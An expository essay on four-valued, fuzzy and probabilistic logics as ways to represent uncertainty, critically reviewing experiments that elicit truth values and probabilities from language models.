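In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap published an article called "How a computer should think". He imagined a computer that answers questions using information entered by several people. These people are generally reliable but sometimes mistaken, so their entries may contradict each other. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so one disagreement about a bridge would allow the computer to answer "yes" to any question. Belnap wanted the computer to report the conflict and keep answering other questions sensibly.

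According to *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026), Belnap's contribution was to interpret the four values of an existing logic as the information available to a computer. He and Alan Ross Anderson had published the logic in 1963, under the name "first-degree entailment", and Michael Dunn had studied a four-valued semantics for it in 1966.

| Value | Has anyone affirmed the claim? | Has anyone denied it? |
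|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No |
| False | No | Yes |
| Neither (a gap) | No | No |
| Both (a glut) | Yes | Yes |

These values describe the computer's entries, not the world. If the only entry about the bridge is mistaken, the claim still has the value "true". A claim with the value "both" can be an ordinary claim about a date, with one correct answer that the computer can't identify. Someone who accepts bivalence can therefore still use Belnap's values. Strawson's gap for "Ana has stopped smoking" is different because the claim itself has no truth value.

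### The rules for "and", "or" and "not"

In two-valued logic, a claim is false whenever it is not true, so one condition is enough to define "and". Belnap–Dunn logic needs two conditions, because having no evidence for a claim is different from having evidence against it:

- There is evidence for "A and B" if there is evidence for A and evidence for B.
- There is evidence against "A and B" if there is evidence against A or evidence against B.

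These conditions produce the whole table:

| A and B | B is true | B is false | B is neither | B is both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A is true** | True | False | Neither | Both |
| **A is false** | False | False | False | False |
| **A is neither** | Neither | False | Neither | False |
| **A is both** | Both | False | False | Both |

Surprisingly, joining a "both" claim and a "neither" claim with "and" gives a claim that is "false". Suppose that people disagree about whether a bridge opened in 1932, and nobody has entered anything about when a tunnel opened. There is no evidence for "The bridge and the tunnel opened in 1932", because there is none for the part about the tunnel. But there is evidence against it, because someone has denied the part about the bridge. Since the only evidence is against the claim, its value is "false".

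*A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) includes computer-checked proofs of this table's main properties and says that the two kinds of ambiguity "resolve pessimistically". The result, "false", is a fair summary of the entries, but a user who reads only that would get the wrong impression of the facts. The person who affirmed the bridge's date may be right, and the tunnel may have opened in the same year.

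The conditions for "or" are the reverse. Evidence for either part is evidence for "A or B", but evidence against "A or B" requires evidence against each part, so if one part is "both" and the other is "neither", "A or B" is "true". "Not" swaps the evidence for a claim with the evidence against it. This leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged, whereas the complement in a Boolean algebra would turn each into the other.

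The four values can be ordered by truth or by information. In the truth order, "false" is lowest and "true" is highest, with "neither" and "both" unranked relative to each other in between. In the information order, "neither" is lowest and "both" is highest, with "true" and "false" in between. A scale from 0 to 1 can represent only the truth order, and the natural place on it for "neither" and "both" is the same point, the middle.

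The rules also prevent a contradiction about one statement from proving unrelated statements. Let A be "The bridge opened in 1932", which has the value "both", and let C be "The mayor has resigned", which people have only denied. The classical argument from A and not-A to C has two steps. Since A is true, "A or C" is true. Since A is also false, C must be true. Belnap–Dunn logic accepts the first step, because evidence for A is evidence for "A or C". It rejects the second, because the only evidence for "A or C" is the evidence for A, and the denial of A doesn't cancel that evidence.

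This protection rules out the second step, which people often need. Someone who knows that the keys are in the car or the kitchen, and learns they aren't in the car, will look in the kitchen. Belnap–Dunn logic doesn't allow this inference in general, since the claim about the car might have the value "both". The logic also has no logical truths. If nobody has entered anything about the bridge, "The bridge opened in 1932 or it didn't" has the value "neither", although users would expect the answer "yes".

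### What four values leave out

If 99 people affirm a claim and one denies it, its value is "both", the same as if one person affirms it and one denies it. A probability would distinguish these cases, so the four values work better alongside a credence than in place of one. For example, "Probably 1932, but one record out of ten gives 1935" conveys both the strength of the evidence and the conflict in it.

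The values also don't record which answers affirm a claim and which deny it. In the earlier example, each of 20 answers calls a different citation wrong and the other 19 correct. One answer affirms "Citation 7 is wrong" and 19 deny it, so the claim has the value "both", as does the same claim about every other citation. The rule for "or" then gives "Some citation is wrong" the value "both" as well, because every part has evidence for and against it. Yet all 20 answers imply that some citation is wrong, and the sets used in Boolean-valued semantics correctly show this.

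### Asking a model to verify a claim and to refute it

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a version of Belnap's computer that gets its information from a language model. They ask the model in one prompt whether it can verify a claim, and in another whether it can refute it. The claim counts as true if the model can only verify it, false if it can only refute it, "both" if it can do both, and "neither" if it can do neither. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer. Their system has a further value for replies that fit none of the options, but it never occurred in 14,400 evaluations.

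The experiment used three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller ones from the same companies. The models judged proposed answers to two sets of 400 questions, with half the answers right and half wrong. One set came from SimpleQA and the other from GPQA, a collection of difficult expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For comparison, the models also judged each answer with a single prompt that allowed only "true" or "false".

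The measure of success was macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. For the verdict "true", F1 combines the share of "true" verdicts that are correct with the share of right answers that receive this verdict. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the corresponding score for "false". Coverage is the share of answers that the method judges "true" or "false" rather than "both" or "neither".

| Questions | Models | F1, single prompt | F1, two prompts | Coverage, two prompts | "Both" | "Neither" |
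|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 0.589 | 30% | 11% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 0.504 | 30% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 0.584 | 31% | 11% |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 0.499 | 30% | 20% |

The single prompt has a coverage of 1 or nearly 1. Using two prompts raised F1 by 0.062 on average, but left 46% of the answers without a verdict and roughly doubled the text the models had to process. The separate results for each model and prompt imply a coverage of about 0.645 for the larger models on GPQA, so the 0.589 in the summary may be too low.

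### Comparison with a confidence threshold

The F1 scores for one prompt and for two prompts are not directly comparable, because they cover different answers. Suppose a model judges 76% of the easier half of the answers correctly and guesses on the rest, getting 50% right. Its overall accuracy is 63%. If it skips the harder half, its accuracy rises to 76%, even though its judgments on the easier half are the same as before. Any method that skips mainly hard cases will produce such a gain.

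A fairer comparison would use a single prompt that asks for a verdict and a confidence level. The tester would keep the 59% of verdicts with the highest confidence, about 236 out of 400, and compare their F1 with the two-prompt method's. Allen and colleagues did not run this test. They object to confidence thresholds because language models' confidence is badly calibrated, but the test only requires that verdicts with higher confidence be right more often. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence for verdicts that are right 80% of the time and 95% for verdicts that are right 60% of the time. The model is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 97% would still select the more accurate group.

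The gains also varied widely. With detailed prompts that included worked examples, GPT-4o's F1 on SimpleQA rose from 0.632 to 0.833, at a coverage of 0.48. But GPT-4o Mini scored lower on GPQA with two prompts than with one, whichever style of prompt it received, even though it skipped between 31% and 56% of the answers. For that model, "both" and "neither" were evidently poor signs that an answer was hard to judge. Without a comparison against a confidence threshold, we can't tell whether the two extra values helped the models decide when to abstain.

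### How the prompt affects "both"

A model that tends to agree with whatever a prompt suggests will verify a claim when asked to verify it and refute it when asked to refute it. It will therefore produce "both" for every claim, even if it has no conflicting information.

The prompts in this experiment make that a serious possibility. The short versions simply ask whether the answer is correct or whether the model can refute it. The detailed versions lead the model in opposite directions. For verification, they request evidence in favour of the answer and describe the goal as "not to find fault". For refutation, they request "an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect". Averaged over the six models, the results were very different:

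| Prompt | Questions | "Both" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | GPQA | 11% | 14% |
| Short | SimpleQA | 8% | 29% |
| Detailed | GPQA | 49% | 2% |
| Detailed | SimpleQA | 44% | 11% |
| Detailed, with worked examples | GPQA | 40% | 3% |
| Detailed, with worked examples | SimpleQA | 31% | 12% |

Allen and colleagues report that "both" was significantly more common than "neither", but with the short prompts "neither" was more common on the two sets of questions. They also argue that wording a claim better could turn some cases of "neither" into definite verdicts, whereas "both" reflects contradictory knowledge that rewording cannot resolve. That argument is hard to reconcile with the table, where changing the prompt raises "both" from 11% to 49% on identical claims.

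Some "both" answers may reflect conflicting information that the model recalled only because the prompt was detailed, rather than mere agreement. Including claims about which there is no conflict, such as "Paris is in France", could separate the two explanations. If a model both verified and refuted those claims, the prompt would have to be the cause.

The differences between companies' models need the same caution. On SimpleQA with the detailed prompts, the two GPT models gave "both" for 59% of the claims and almost never gave "neither". The Llama models gave "both" for 53%. The Claude models gave "both" for 20% and "neither" for 30%, which Allen and colleagues interpret as greater caution. But with the same prompts on GPQA, the Claude models gave "both" for 48% of the claims, close to the 53% for GPT and 45% for Llama. Newer models have replaced all six since the experiment in May 2025,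 so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems that people use now.

Two of the examples also show that "neither" does not reliably indicate a lack of evidence. GPT-4o gave "neither" for the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart. Low doses protect the heart in some people and carry a risk of bleeding in others, so there is evidence on both sides, and by Belnap's definitions the label should have been "both". A model also gave "neither" for the claim that America was discovered in 1492, although it mentioned the indigenous peoples and Norse explorers who arrived earlier. It chose that label because "discovered" can mean discovered by Europeans or by anyone.

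The method looks more convincing when the evidence for and against a claim comes from different sources, as in Belnap's story. Allen and colleagues wrote a small medical database of 228 statements, with some deliberate errors such as a rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. A program derived 712 further statements from it, and GPT-4o then checked them. Its disagreements with the database produced 92 cases of "both", including the claim that each of 25 opioids is non-addictive. These contradictions did not make every other statement derivable. Because the errors were deliberate, the 92 cases do not show how often the method would find real mistakes, but "both" clearly means here that the database and the model disagree and someone should check which is right.

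### Three scores that need not add up to 1

Neutrosophic logic, which Florentin Smarandache introduced in the 1990s, replaces Belnap's yes-or-no conditions with numbers. Each statement has degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity, which are each between 0 and 1 and need not add up to 1. Leaving indeterminacy aside, Belnap's "both" corresponds to degrees of truth and falsity of 1, and "neither" to degrees of 0.

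Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, asked four older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, to score five statements in this way. Each model scored each statement five times, for a total of 100 evaluations. In 66 of them the sum was greater than 1, a result that they call "hyper-truth". These are the average scores:

| Statement | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity | Sum above 1 |
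|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to save an innocent life is both right and wrong | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 95% |
| It will rain in New York tomorrow | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.305 | 70% |
| John is 1.75 m tall, therefore he is tall | 0.562 | 0.345 | 0.242 | 60% |
| The number of stars in the universe is even | 0.160 | 0.865 | 0.280 | 55% |
| This sentence is false | 0.120 | 0.865 | 0.370 | 50% |

They compare the 66% with the 50% they would expect if every combination of scores were equally likely, and conclude that the models are systematically biased toward sums above 1.

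The correct figure is 5/6, or about 83%. The possible combinations fill a cube with sides of length 1. Those with a sum of at most 1 fill a pyramid in one corner, with a base of area 1/2 and a height of 1. Its volume is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6, which leaves 5/6 of the cube for sums above 1. (One half would be correct for two scores.) If the models use only multiples of 0.1, 1,045 of the 1,331 combinations, or 79%, have a sum above 1. So 66% is below the rate for random scores.

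Random scoring is not a very informative standard, because a sum of truth, indeterminacy and falsity above 1 does not necessarily indicate a conflict. If a model gives a statement a truth of 0.6 and a falsity of 0.4, as it would with ordinary probabilities, any indeterminacy pushes the sum above 1. A better sign of conflict is that truth and falsity alone add up to more than 1. Their average sum was above 1 only for the statement about lying, at 1.075, and ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 for the other four.

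Even that result is hard to interpret. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache take it to mean that the models found truth in both "lying is right" and "lying is wrong". But the models scored a single sentence, which says that lying is both right and wrong. A model that rates this sentence as roughly half true would give similar scores without rating either part as true.

Each category also had only one statement. Repeating it 20 times gives a good estimate of how these models score that sentence, but not of how they would score other moral dilemmas or predictions. The statistical test that found a difference between categories (p = 0.023) therefore compared five individual sentences.

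The study does show that the format of a report affects its content. When the models had to give three scores that added up to 1, the average indeterminacy of the statement about the stars fell from 0.865 to 0.482. Scaling down the three original averages to add up to 1 would have lowered it only to 0.66. For the statement about lying, the truth score fell from 0.605 to 0.338, close to the 0.38 that scaling would give. A tester who uses only one format may therefore attribute to the model an effect of the format.

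#### Mason's replication

Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, gave the same five statements to models from other companies, namely Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. He was responding to an early release of the study, in which 7 of 20 evaluations had a sum above 1. The original prompts were not available, so he wrote his own and described the result as a parallel experiment. The sum was above 1 in 104 of his 124 evaluations (84%), almost exactly the rate for random scores. The rate ranged from 64% for Mistral Medium 3.1 to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.

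Mason checked that the models were not scoring at random by giving three of them obvious truths such as "2+2=4". The prompt also asked them to list what they could not evaluate. The average indeterminacy was 0.03, compared with 0.74 for the original five statements.

His more important finding is that a model can give the same three numbers to statements that are uncertain for different reasons, even though the numbers were meant to distinguish them. Mistral's model usually gave a truth of 0, an indeterminacy of 1 and a falsity of 0 to the paradox, the statement about the stars and the prediction of rain. Its lists of limitations were more informative. The list for the paradox included self-reference, and the list for the stars included the fact that nobody could count them exactly. In all five models, the lists for these two statements had less than 10% of their words in common.

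The small overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, since a text about stars and a text about sentences will use different words anyway. A stricter test would keep the subject the same and change only the reason for the uncertainty. For example, one prompt could supply no record of when a bridge opened, and another could supply two records that disagree. If the model's explanations cited missing information in the first case and conflicting records in the second, the topic could not account for the difference.

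Mason also asked three of the models, in one plain sentence, to identify any difficulties in deciding whether each statement was true, without mentioning neutrosophic logic or requesting scores. All ten main themes from the earlier lists reappeared in every model's answers. So a user who wants to know why a model is unsure can ask it, and may not need a third or fourth truth value. "I have no record of the opening" and "I have two records that disagree" are clearer than "neither" and "both", and a reader can check them.

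## Whether confidence in a compound claim follows from confidence in its parts

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result. The right credence is 0.5 for "It landed heads" and 0.5 for "It landed tails". It is also 0.5 for "It landed heads and it landed heads", which repeats one claim, but 0 for "It landed heads and it landed tails". Both compounds join two claims with a credence of 0.5, so no formula can calculate the right credence in "A and B" from the credences in A and B alone. The same is true of "or", since the right credence is 0.5 for "heads or heads" and 1 for "heads or tails". Credence is therefore not truth-functional, although the credence in not-A is always 1 minus the credence in A.

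Some formulas calculate a compound claim's degree of truth from the degrees of its parts. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, in *Fuzzy Logic*, describe fuzzy logics as systems in which the degree of truth of "Carles is tall and Chris is rich" depends only on the degrees of its two parts. Because credences also run from 0 to 1, people may mistakenly apply these formulas to them.

### How three plausible rules leave only 0 and 1

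Suppose that someone adopts three rules for credences:

- "A and B" gets the smaller of the two values.
- If A has the value x, not-A has the value 1 − x.
- Statements that are equivalent in classical logic get the same value.

Suppose a model's confidence values follow three rules: "not-A" has the value 1 minus the value of A, "A and B" has the smaller of the values of A and B, and claims that are equivalent in classical logic have the same value. If A has the value x, then "A and not-A" has the value min(x, 1 − x). All contradictions are equivalent in classical logic, so this must equal the value of "1 = 2 and 1 ≠ 2", which is 0 because "1 = 2" has the value 0. Therefore x is either 0 or 1, and the model cannot assign 70% confidence to any claim.

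Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, made a version of this theorem famous. He used two ways of writing "If A then B", which classical logic treats as equivalent:

- Not (A and not-B)
- B, or (not-A and not-B)

If A has the value 0.2 and B has 0.4, the first statement has the value 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.8. With "or" as the larger value, the second has max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) = 0.6. This pair of values therefore violates the third rule. Elkan repeated the test with A and B negated or exchanged, and showed that any two claims must have either the same value or values that add up to 1. The system then has at most two values, and if one claim is certain, they are 0 and 1.

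### The dispute over Elkan's theorem

Elkan concluded that an engineer who simplifies a large set of fuzzy rules may replace a statement with a classically equivalent one without noticing that its value changes, so long chains of fuzzy reasoning can become inconsistent. He thought fuzzy logic succeeded in devices such as camcorder stabilisers because they used few rules and did not chain them together.

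*Partial Truth is not Uncertainty*, a reply by Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets in the same issue, accepts the first two rules for degrees of truth but rejects the third. Elkan's first statement reduces to "not-A or B", and his second expands to "(not-A or B) and (B or not-B)". The two always agree only if "B or not-B" is always completely true, which fuzzy logicians who use these rules already deny for borderline cases. On this view, the theorem's unwanted result comes from an assumption that Elkan added to fuzzy logic.

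But they agreed with Elkan about uncertainty. If every claim is either true or false and the numbers express how strongly someone believes it, classically equivalent claims must get equal numbers, and no complete set of formulas for "and", "or" and "not" will work. They credited this point to Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, who made it in the 1930s. So the theorem rules out using the minimum for credences, but not for partial truth.

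Another reply in the same issue shows how easily uncertainty is confused with partial truth. De Silva and Attikiouzel imagined that an aeroplane carrying John Doe had crashed in a remote place. A fuzzy system might give 0.5 to both "John Doe is alive" and "John Doe is dead", and would then have to answer that it is half true that he is both dead and alive. They took this as an objection to fuzzy logic itself, but the system's mistake was to record missing information as half-truth, since John Doe is either alive or dead. The forum post *Deleting paradoxes with fuzzy logic* has an example of partial truth without uncertainty. Someone who says "my mother was half Irish" is not expressing doubt about her ancestry. "She was Irish and she wasn't" makes some sense, unlike "John Doe is dead and alive".

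Dubois, Prade and Smets recommended possibility theory for representing uncertainty. It gives a claim two numbers. The claim's possibility measures how compatible it is with the available information, and its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. If there is no news of someone who was in a crash, "alive" and "dead" both have possibility 1 and necessity 0. This distinguishes complete ignorance from knowing that a coin is fair, which a single credence of 0.5 does not. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities, and the necessity of "A and B" is the smaller of the two necessities. But the possibility of "A and B" doesn't follow from the possibilities of its parts. For example, "alive" and "dead" are each fully possible, but "alive and dead" is impossible.

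In his answer to the critics, Elkan doubted that the distinction between partial truth and uncertainty is well defined. He suggested that the degree to which a man of 1.80 m is tall might be the probability that someone would label him tall, given only his height. This suggestion helps his critics more than him. It makes the degree a credence about labels, and taking the minimum of the credences in "tall" and "not tall" gives the wrong result for their conjunction. If everyone applies exactly one of the two labels, the probability that someone applies both is 0, whatever the man's height.

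The two sides also disagreed about an example in which Elkan defined a watermelon as red inside and green outside. He supposed that the evidence for red inside had strength 0.5 and the evidence for green outside had strength 0.8. Taking the minimum gives the conjunction a strength of 0.5, but he thought it should be higher because the two signs support each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets answered that no probability behaves like this, since a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. They were right, but Elkan's intuition is partly sound. If the 0.5 was assigned before anyone looked at the green skin, it is out of date and shouldn't be combined with the current 0.8. Seeing the skin should raise it, perhaps to 0.7, and the conjunction may then exceed 0.5.

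A reviewer of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) later called the theorem an "almost obvious fact". Elkan's paper had become infamous among fuzzy logicians after winning a prize. The article *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* attributes the whole controversy to confusing degrees of belief with degrees of truth. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, also rejects Elkan's argument, but says fuzzy logicians still need to give a positive reason for using their logic to model vagueness or uncertainty. The coin example shows that they can't give one for using truth-functional rules to model uncertainty about claims that are true or false.

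### Three claims at 70%

Suppose that a model makes three claims about a bridge and has a credence of 0.7 in each. Three common ways of combining the numbers give very different results:

| Method | Calculation | "All three claims are true" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak "and" | min(0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 |
| Multiplication, as for independent claims | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.343 |
| Strong "and" | 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 − 2 | 0.1 |

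The first and last results, 0.7 and 0.1, are the highest and lowest probabilities that the conjunction can have. Suppose there are ten equally likely situations and each claim is false in three of them. If all three claims are false in the same three situations, they are all true in the other seven, which gives 0.7. If no two claims are false together, nine situations contain a false claim, leaving one in which all three are true, which gives 0.1. The errors can't overlap more than in the first case or less than in the second.

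If claims A and B have probabilities x and y, the probability of "A and B" lies between max(0, x + y − 1) and min(x, y), as Elkan also noted. These bounds are, respectively, the strong and weak "and" of Łukasiewicz logic. The probability of "A or B" lies between the weak "or", max(x, y), and the strong "or", min(1, x + y). The formulas therefore work well as bounds on the credence in a compound claim, although they fail as rules for calculating it.

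Both extremes can occur in practice. If the model took all three claims from one article, which may be about a different bridge, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the probability that all are true will be close to 0.7. At the other extreme, suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.3 each to 1931, 1932 and 1933 as the opening year, and 0.1 to all other years combined. Then "It didn't open in 1931", "It didn't open in 1932" and "It didn't open in 1933" each have a probability of 0.7, but all three are true only if it opened in another year, which has a probability of 0.1.

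The range of possible probabilities for a whole answer widens as the answer gets longer. If ten claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and is about 0.35 if the claims are independent. If each of 20 citations has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is between 5% and 100%, or about 64% if the errors are independent. Readers can infer little about the whole answer from a percentage after every sentence unless the model also reports which claims depend on the same source.

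Some current software uses these formulas to combine numbers from language models. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) describes a system that stores a lower and an upper value for each statement. Both can come from a language-inference model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. The lower value is the degree of support, and the upper is 1 minus the degree of contradiction. The system uses the strong "and" to combine statements. If the lower values really are lower limits on probabilities, this is safe because it gives the guaranteed minimum. It would be wrong for exact probabilities or upper limits. Joining a claim with a probability of 0.7 to itself would give 0.4, although repeating a claim doesn't make it less likely.

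### "Probably" as the graded statement

Fuzzy logic can describe credences correctly if it assigns degrees of truth to statements about a claim's probability instead of to the claim itself. In *Fuzzy Logic and Probability*, Hájek, Godo and Esteva (1995) leave the claim true or false and treat "The claim is probable" as a separate, graded statement. If the probability that the bridge opened in 1932 is 0.8, then "The bridge opened in 1932" is either true or false, and "It is probable that the bridge opened in 1932" is true to degree 0.8.

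The result is a logic with two layers. The inner layer contains ordinary claims and the classical "and", "or" and "not". The outer layer contains statements of the form Pr(A), meaning "A is probable", joined by the connectives of Łukasiewicz logic. In the coin example, "Heads is probable and tails is probable" has the value 0.5 if the outer "and" is the weak one, while "Heads and tails is probable" has the value 0. These values don't conflict because they belong to different statements. The outer layer is truth-functional, but Pr(A and B) is one of its basic statements, so its value does not follow from those of Pr(A) and Pr(B).

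Four kinds of axiom link the layers. An arrow inside the brackets is the classical "if", and one outside is the Łukasiewicz "if", with the value min(1, 1 − x + y). A double arrow is completely true when both sides have the same value. All the axioms must be completely true:

1. Pr(A), whenever A is an axiom of classical logic
2. Pr(A → B) → (Pr(A) → Pr(B))
3. Pr(not-A) ↔ not Pr(A)
4. Pr(A or B) ↔ [(Pr(A) → Pr(A and B)) → Pr(B)]

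The fourth looks obscure, but it is the addition rule for probabilities. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.7, B has 0.6, and "A and B" has 0.4. The inner conditional, Pr(A) → Pr(A and B), has the value 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. The whole right-hand side then has the value 1 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.9. In general, the right-hand side is

1 − (1 − P(A) + P(A and B)) + P(B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The cap at 1 never changes a value, for two reasons. First, "A and B" is never more probable than A. Second, B can be true only together with A or when A is false, so its probability is at most P(A and B) + 1 − P(A). If A and B cannot both be true, the last term of the result is 0 and the probabilities add, as the standard axioms require.

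Hájek and colleagues prove that an assignment of degrees satisfies all four kinds of axiom exactly when the degrees are probabilities. They also prove that the degree to which the logic can establish Pr(A) from a set of premises is the lowest probability of A that those premises allow. If the premises give each of three unrelated claims a probability of at least 0.7, the highest degree to which the logic can establish that their conjunction is probable is 0.1.

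This is a natural way to model a report such as "probably", because it separates the content, which is true or false, from the statement about credence, which can be more or less accurate. But the logic uses "probable" in a technical sense. By the third axiom, "It isn't probable that the coin landed heads" and "It is probable that it landed tails" have the same value, 0.5, though in ordinary English the first sounds true and the second sounds false. Most people would also simply call a claim with a probability of 0.97 probable, not probable to degree 0.97. A closer model of everyday speech would need a curve that converts probabilities into degrees of truth, with values near 0 for most probabilities below one half.

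*Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (2026) extends the language with constants for particular degrees and an operator that gives 1 to completely true statements and 0 to all others. Together these can express a yes-or-no statement such as "The probability of A is at least 0.75", which is needed to set a threshold for answering.

Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2025), in *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics*, study probabilistic logics that also cover knowledge and action. In one of their examples, a robot fetches an item from a warehouse. It finds the right item with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. An observer doesn't know whether the light is on and has no probability for it. One operator in the logic takes the lowest value of a statement over all the situations the observer can't rule out, and another takes the highest. Applied to "The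 robot will probably find the right item", they give 0.2 and 0.8. The observer can report this range without inventing a probability for the light. A single report of 0.5 would assume that on and off are equally likely.

Checking whether a conclusion follows from given premises in this logic has been proved PSPACE-complete, at least when each situation leads to only finitely many others. A computer can therefore do it with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the statements, but probably not always quickly. The basic many-valued logic of probability can also be translated into a better-known two-valued one, and back, without changing which conclusions follow from which premises. The two-valued logic uses inequalities such as "P(A) + P(B) is at least 1". Graded statements about probability are therefore a convenience that simplifies the notation and axioms, and using them doesn't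 commit anyone to partial truth in the world.

### Credence as expected degree of truth

The two-layer logic requires that the claim itself be true or false, so it doesn't cover a model's uncertainty about a vague claim. For this case, Nicholas Smith, who defends degrees of truth, proposes that credence in a claim should equal its expected degree of truth. This is the average of the claim's degrees of truth across all possible situations, weighted by the probability of each situation. If the claim is completely true or completely false in every situation, this average is just the claim's probability.

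Suppose a man in plain view is 1.75 m tall, which makes "He is tall" true to degree 0.5. A second man is behind a screen and is equally likely to be 2.05 m or 1.50 m tall, so "He is tall" is equally likely to be true to degree 1 or 0. The expected degree of truth is 0.5 for both men (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 for the second). A model that follows Smith's rule and reports one number will therefore report 0.5 for both, even though moving the screen would settle whether the second man is tall and no further information would settle it for the first.

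Compound claims can reveal the difference:

| Claim | Man in plain view | Man behind the screen |
|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| He is not tall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| He is tall and not tall (weak "and") | 0.5 | 0 |
| He is tall or not tall (weak "or") | 0.5 | 1 |
| He is tall and not tall (strong "and") | 0 | 0 |
| He is tall or not tall (strong "or") | 1 | 1 |

With the weak connectives, the credences in the parts are the same for both men, but the credences in the compounds differ. So credence in a compound is not determined by credences in its parts, even for someone who believes that the compound's truth value is determined by the truth values of its parts. The formulas for the connectives use the parts' truth values in each situation, and averaging over situations discards those values.

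With the strong connectives, we can't tell the two men apart in this way, but the credences obey the addition rule in the fourth axiom above, extended to partly true claims. The credence in "A or B" plus the credence in "A and B" equals the credence in A plus the credence in B. This follows because min(1, x + y) and max(0, x + y − 1) add up to x + y for any degrees x and y, so the equality holds in every situation and therefore also for the averages.

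Smith's proposal also gives a way to score vague claims. The Brier score needs an outcome, and a borderline man seemed to supply none. If the outcome can be a degree of truth v, the penalty for a report r is (v − r)², and the expected penalty is lowest when r is the expected value of v. The penalty for a report of 0.5 is then 0 for the man in plain view and 0.25 for the man behind the screen, whichever height he turns out to have. This difference is sensible, because the first report leaves nothing out and the second reflects ignorance of the man's height. But a grader would still have to know that the first man's degree is 0.5 and not 0.4, and the proposal doesn't help answer Keefe's question about what could fix such a number.

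### Whether people accept "tall and not tall"

Under the weak "and", "He is tall and not tall" can be up to half true of a borderline man, but it has the lowest value under the strong "and", in probability theory and in Boolean-valued semantics.

In an experiment published in 2011, Sam Alxatib and Jeffry Pelletier showed 76 people a picture of five men, from 5 ft 4 in to 6 ft 6 in, and asked whether various sentences about each man were true or false. Nearly half accepted "tall and not tall" for the man of 5 ft 11 in, but far fewer accepted it for the shortest and tallest men. This is hard to reconcile with the view that speakers treat every sentence of the form "A and not-A" as plainly false.

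The result doesn't confirm the weak "and", however. Only about a quarter of the participants accepted "He is not tall" for the same man, so more people accepted the conjunction than accepted this part of it. Under the weak "and", a conjunction can't be truer than either part. The share of people who accept a sentence need not equal its degree of truth, but the weak "and" would still lead us to expect no more people to accept the conjunction than either part. A simpler explanation is that people take "tall and not tall" to mean "in between", which is completely true of him. If so, the answers show how people describe borderline cases but don't settle how "and" combines degrees of truth.

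### Whether models' probabilities obey the rules for "not", "or" and "and"

For claims that are true or false, probability theory sets conditions that a model's answers should meet, but it doesn't determine the credence in a compound from the credences in its parts. A researcher can check these conditions without knowing the right answers, by asking the model about related claims in separate prompts.

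Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested how models handle "not" and "or" using 160 items, each with exactly three possible labels. In most items, the labels were that one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They asked whether a given label applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the chance that its first output would be "yes" and from the percentage it stated when asked for one.

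| Measure | Jev | Qwen, first output | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| "Yes" to both A and not-A, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both A and not-A, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average sum for the three labels (should be 1) | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| P(A or B) minus P(A) + P(B) (should be 0) | −0.137 | −0.041 | Not tested |

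Jev did best on "not", but its errors were still about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. It did worse on "or". Since exactly one of the three labels applies, single labels should get 1/3 on average, but Jev gave them 0.38. It also gave "A or B" about 0.04 less than the required average of 2/3. The sum of two single labels was therefore too high and "A or B" too low, which accounts for the whole gap of 0.137 between them. People also tend to give probabilities that add up to more than 1 when they judge three or more exclusive possibilities one at a time.

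The two methods of measuring Qwen's confidence erred in opposite directions. Judged by its first output, Qwen rejected both a claim and its negation in 41% of pairs. For example, Li and colleagues found that it gave an average confidence of 0.11 to the claim that one sentence entails the other, and only 0.42 to the negation of that claim. Qwen's stated percentages leaned slightly towards accepting both. So part of the incoherence comes from how researchers extract the number, and a result for one method should not be applied to the other.

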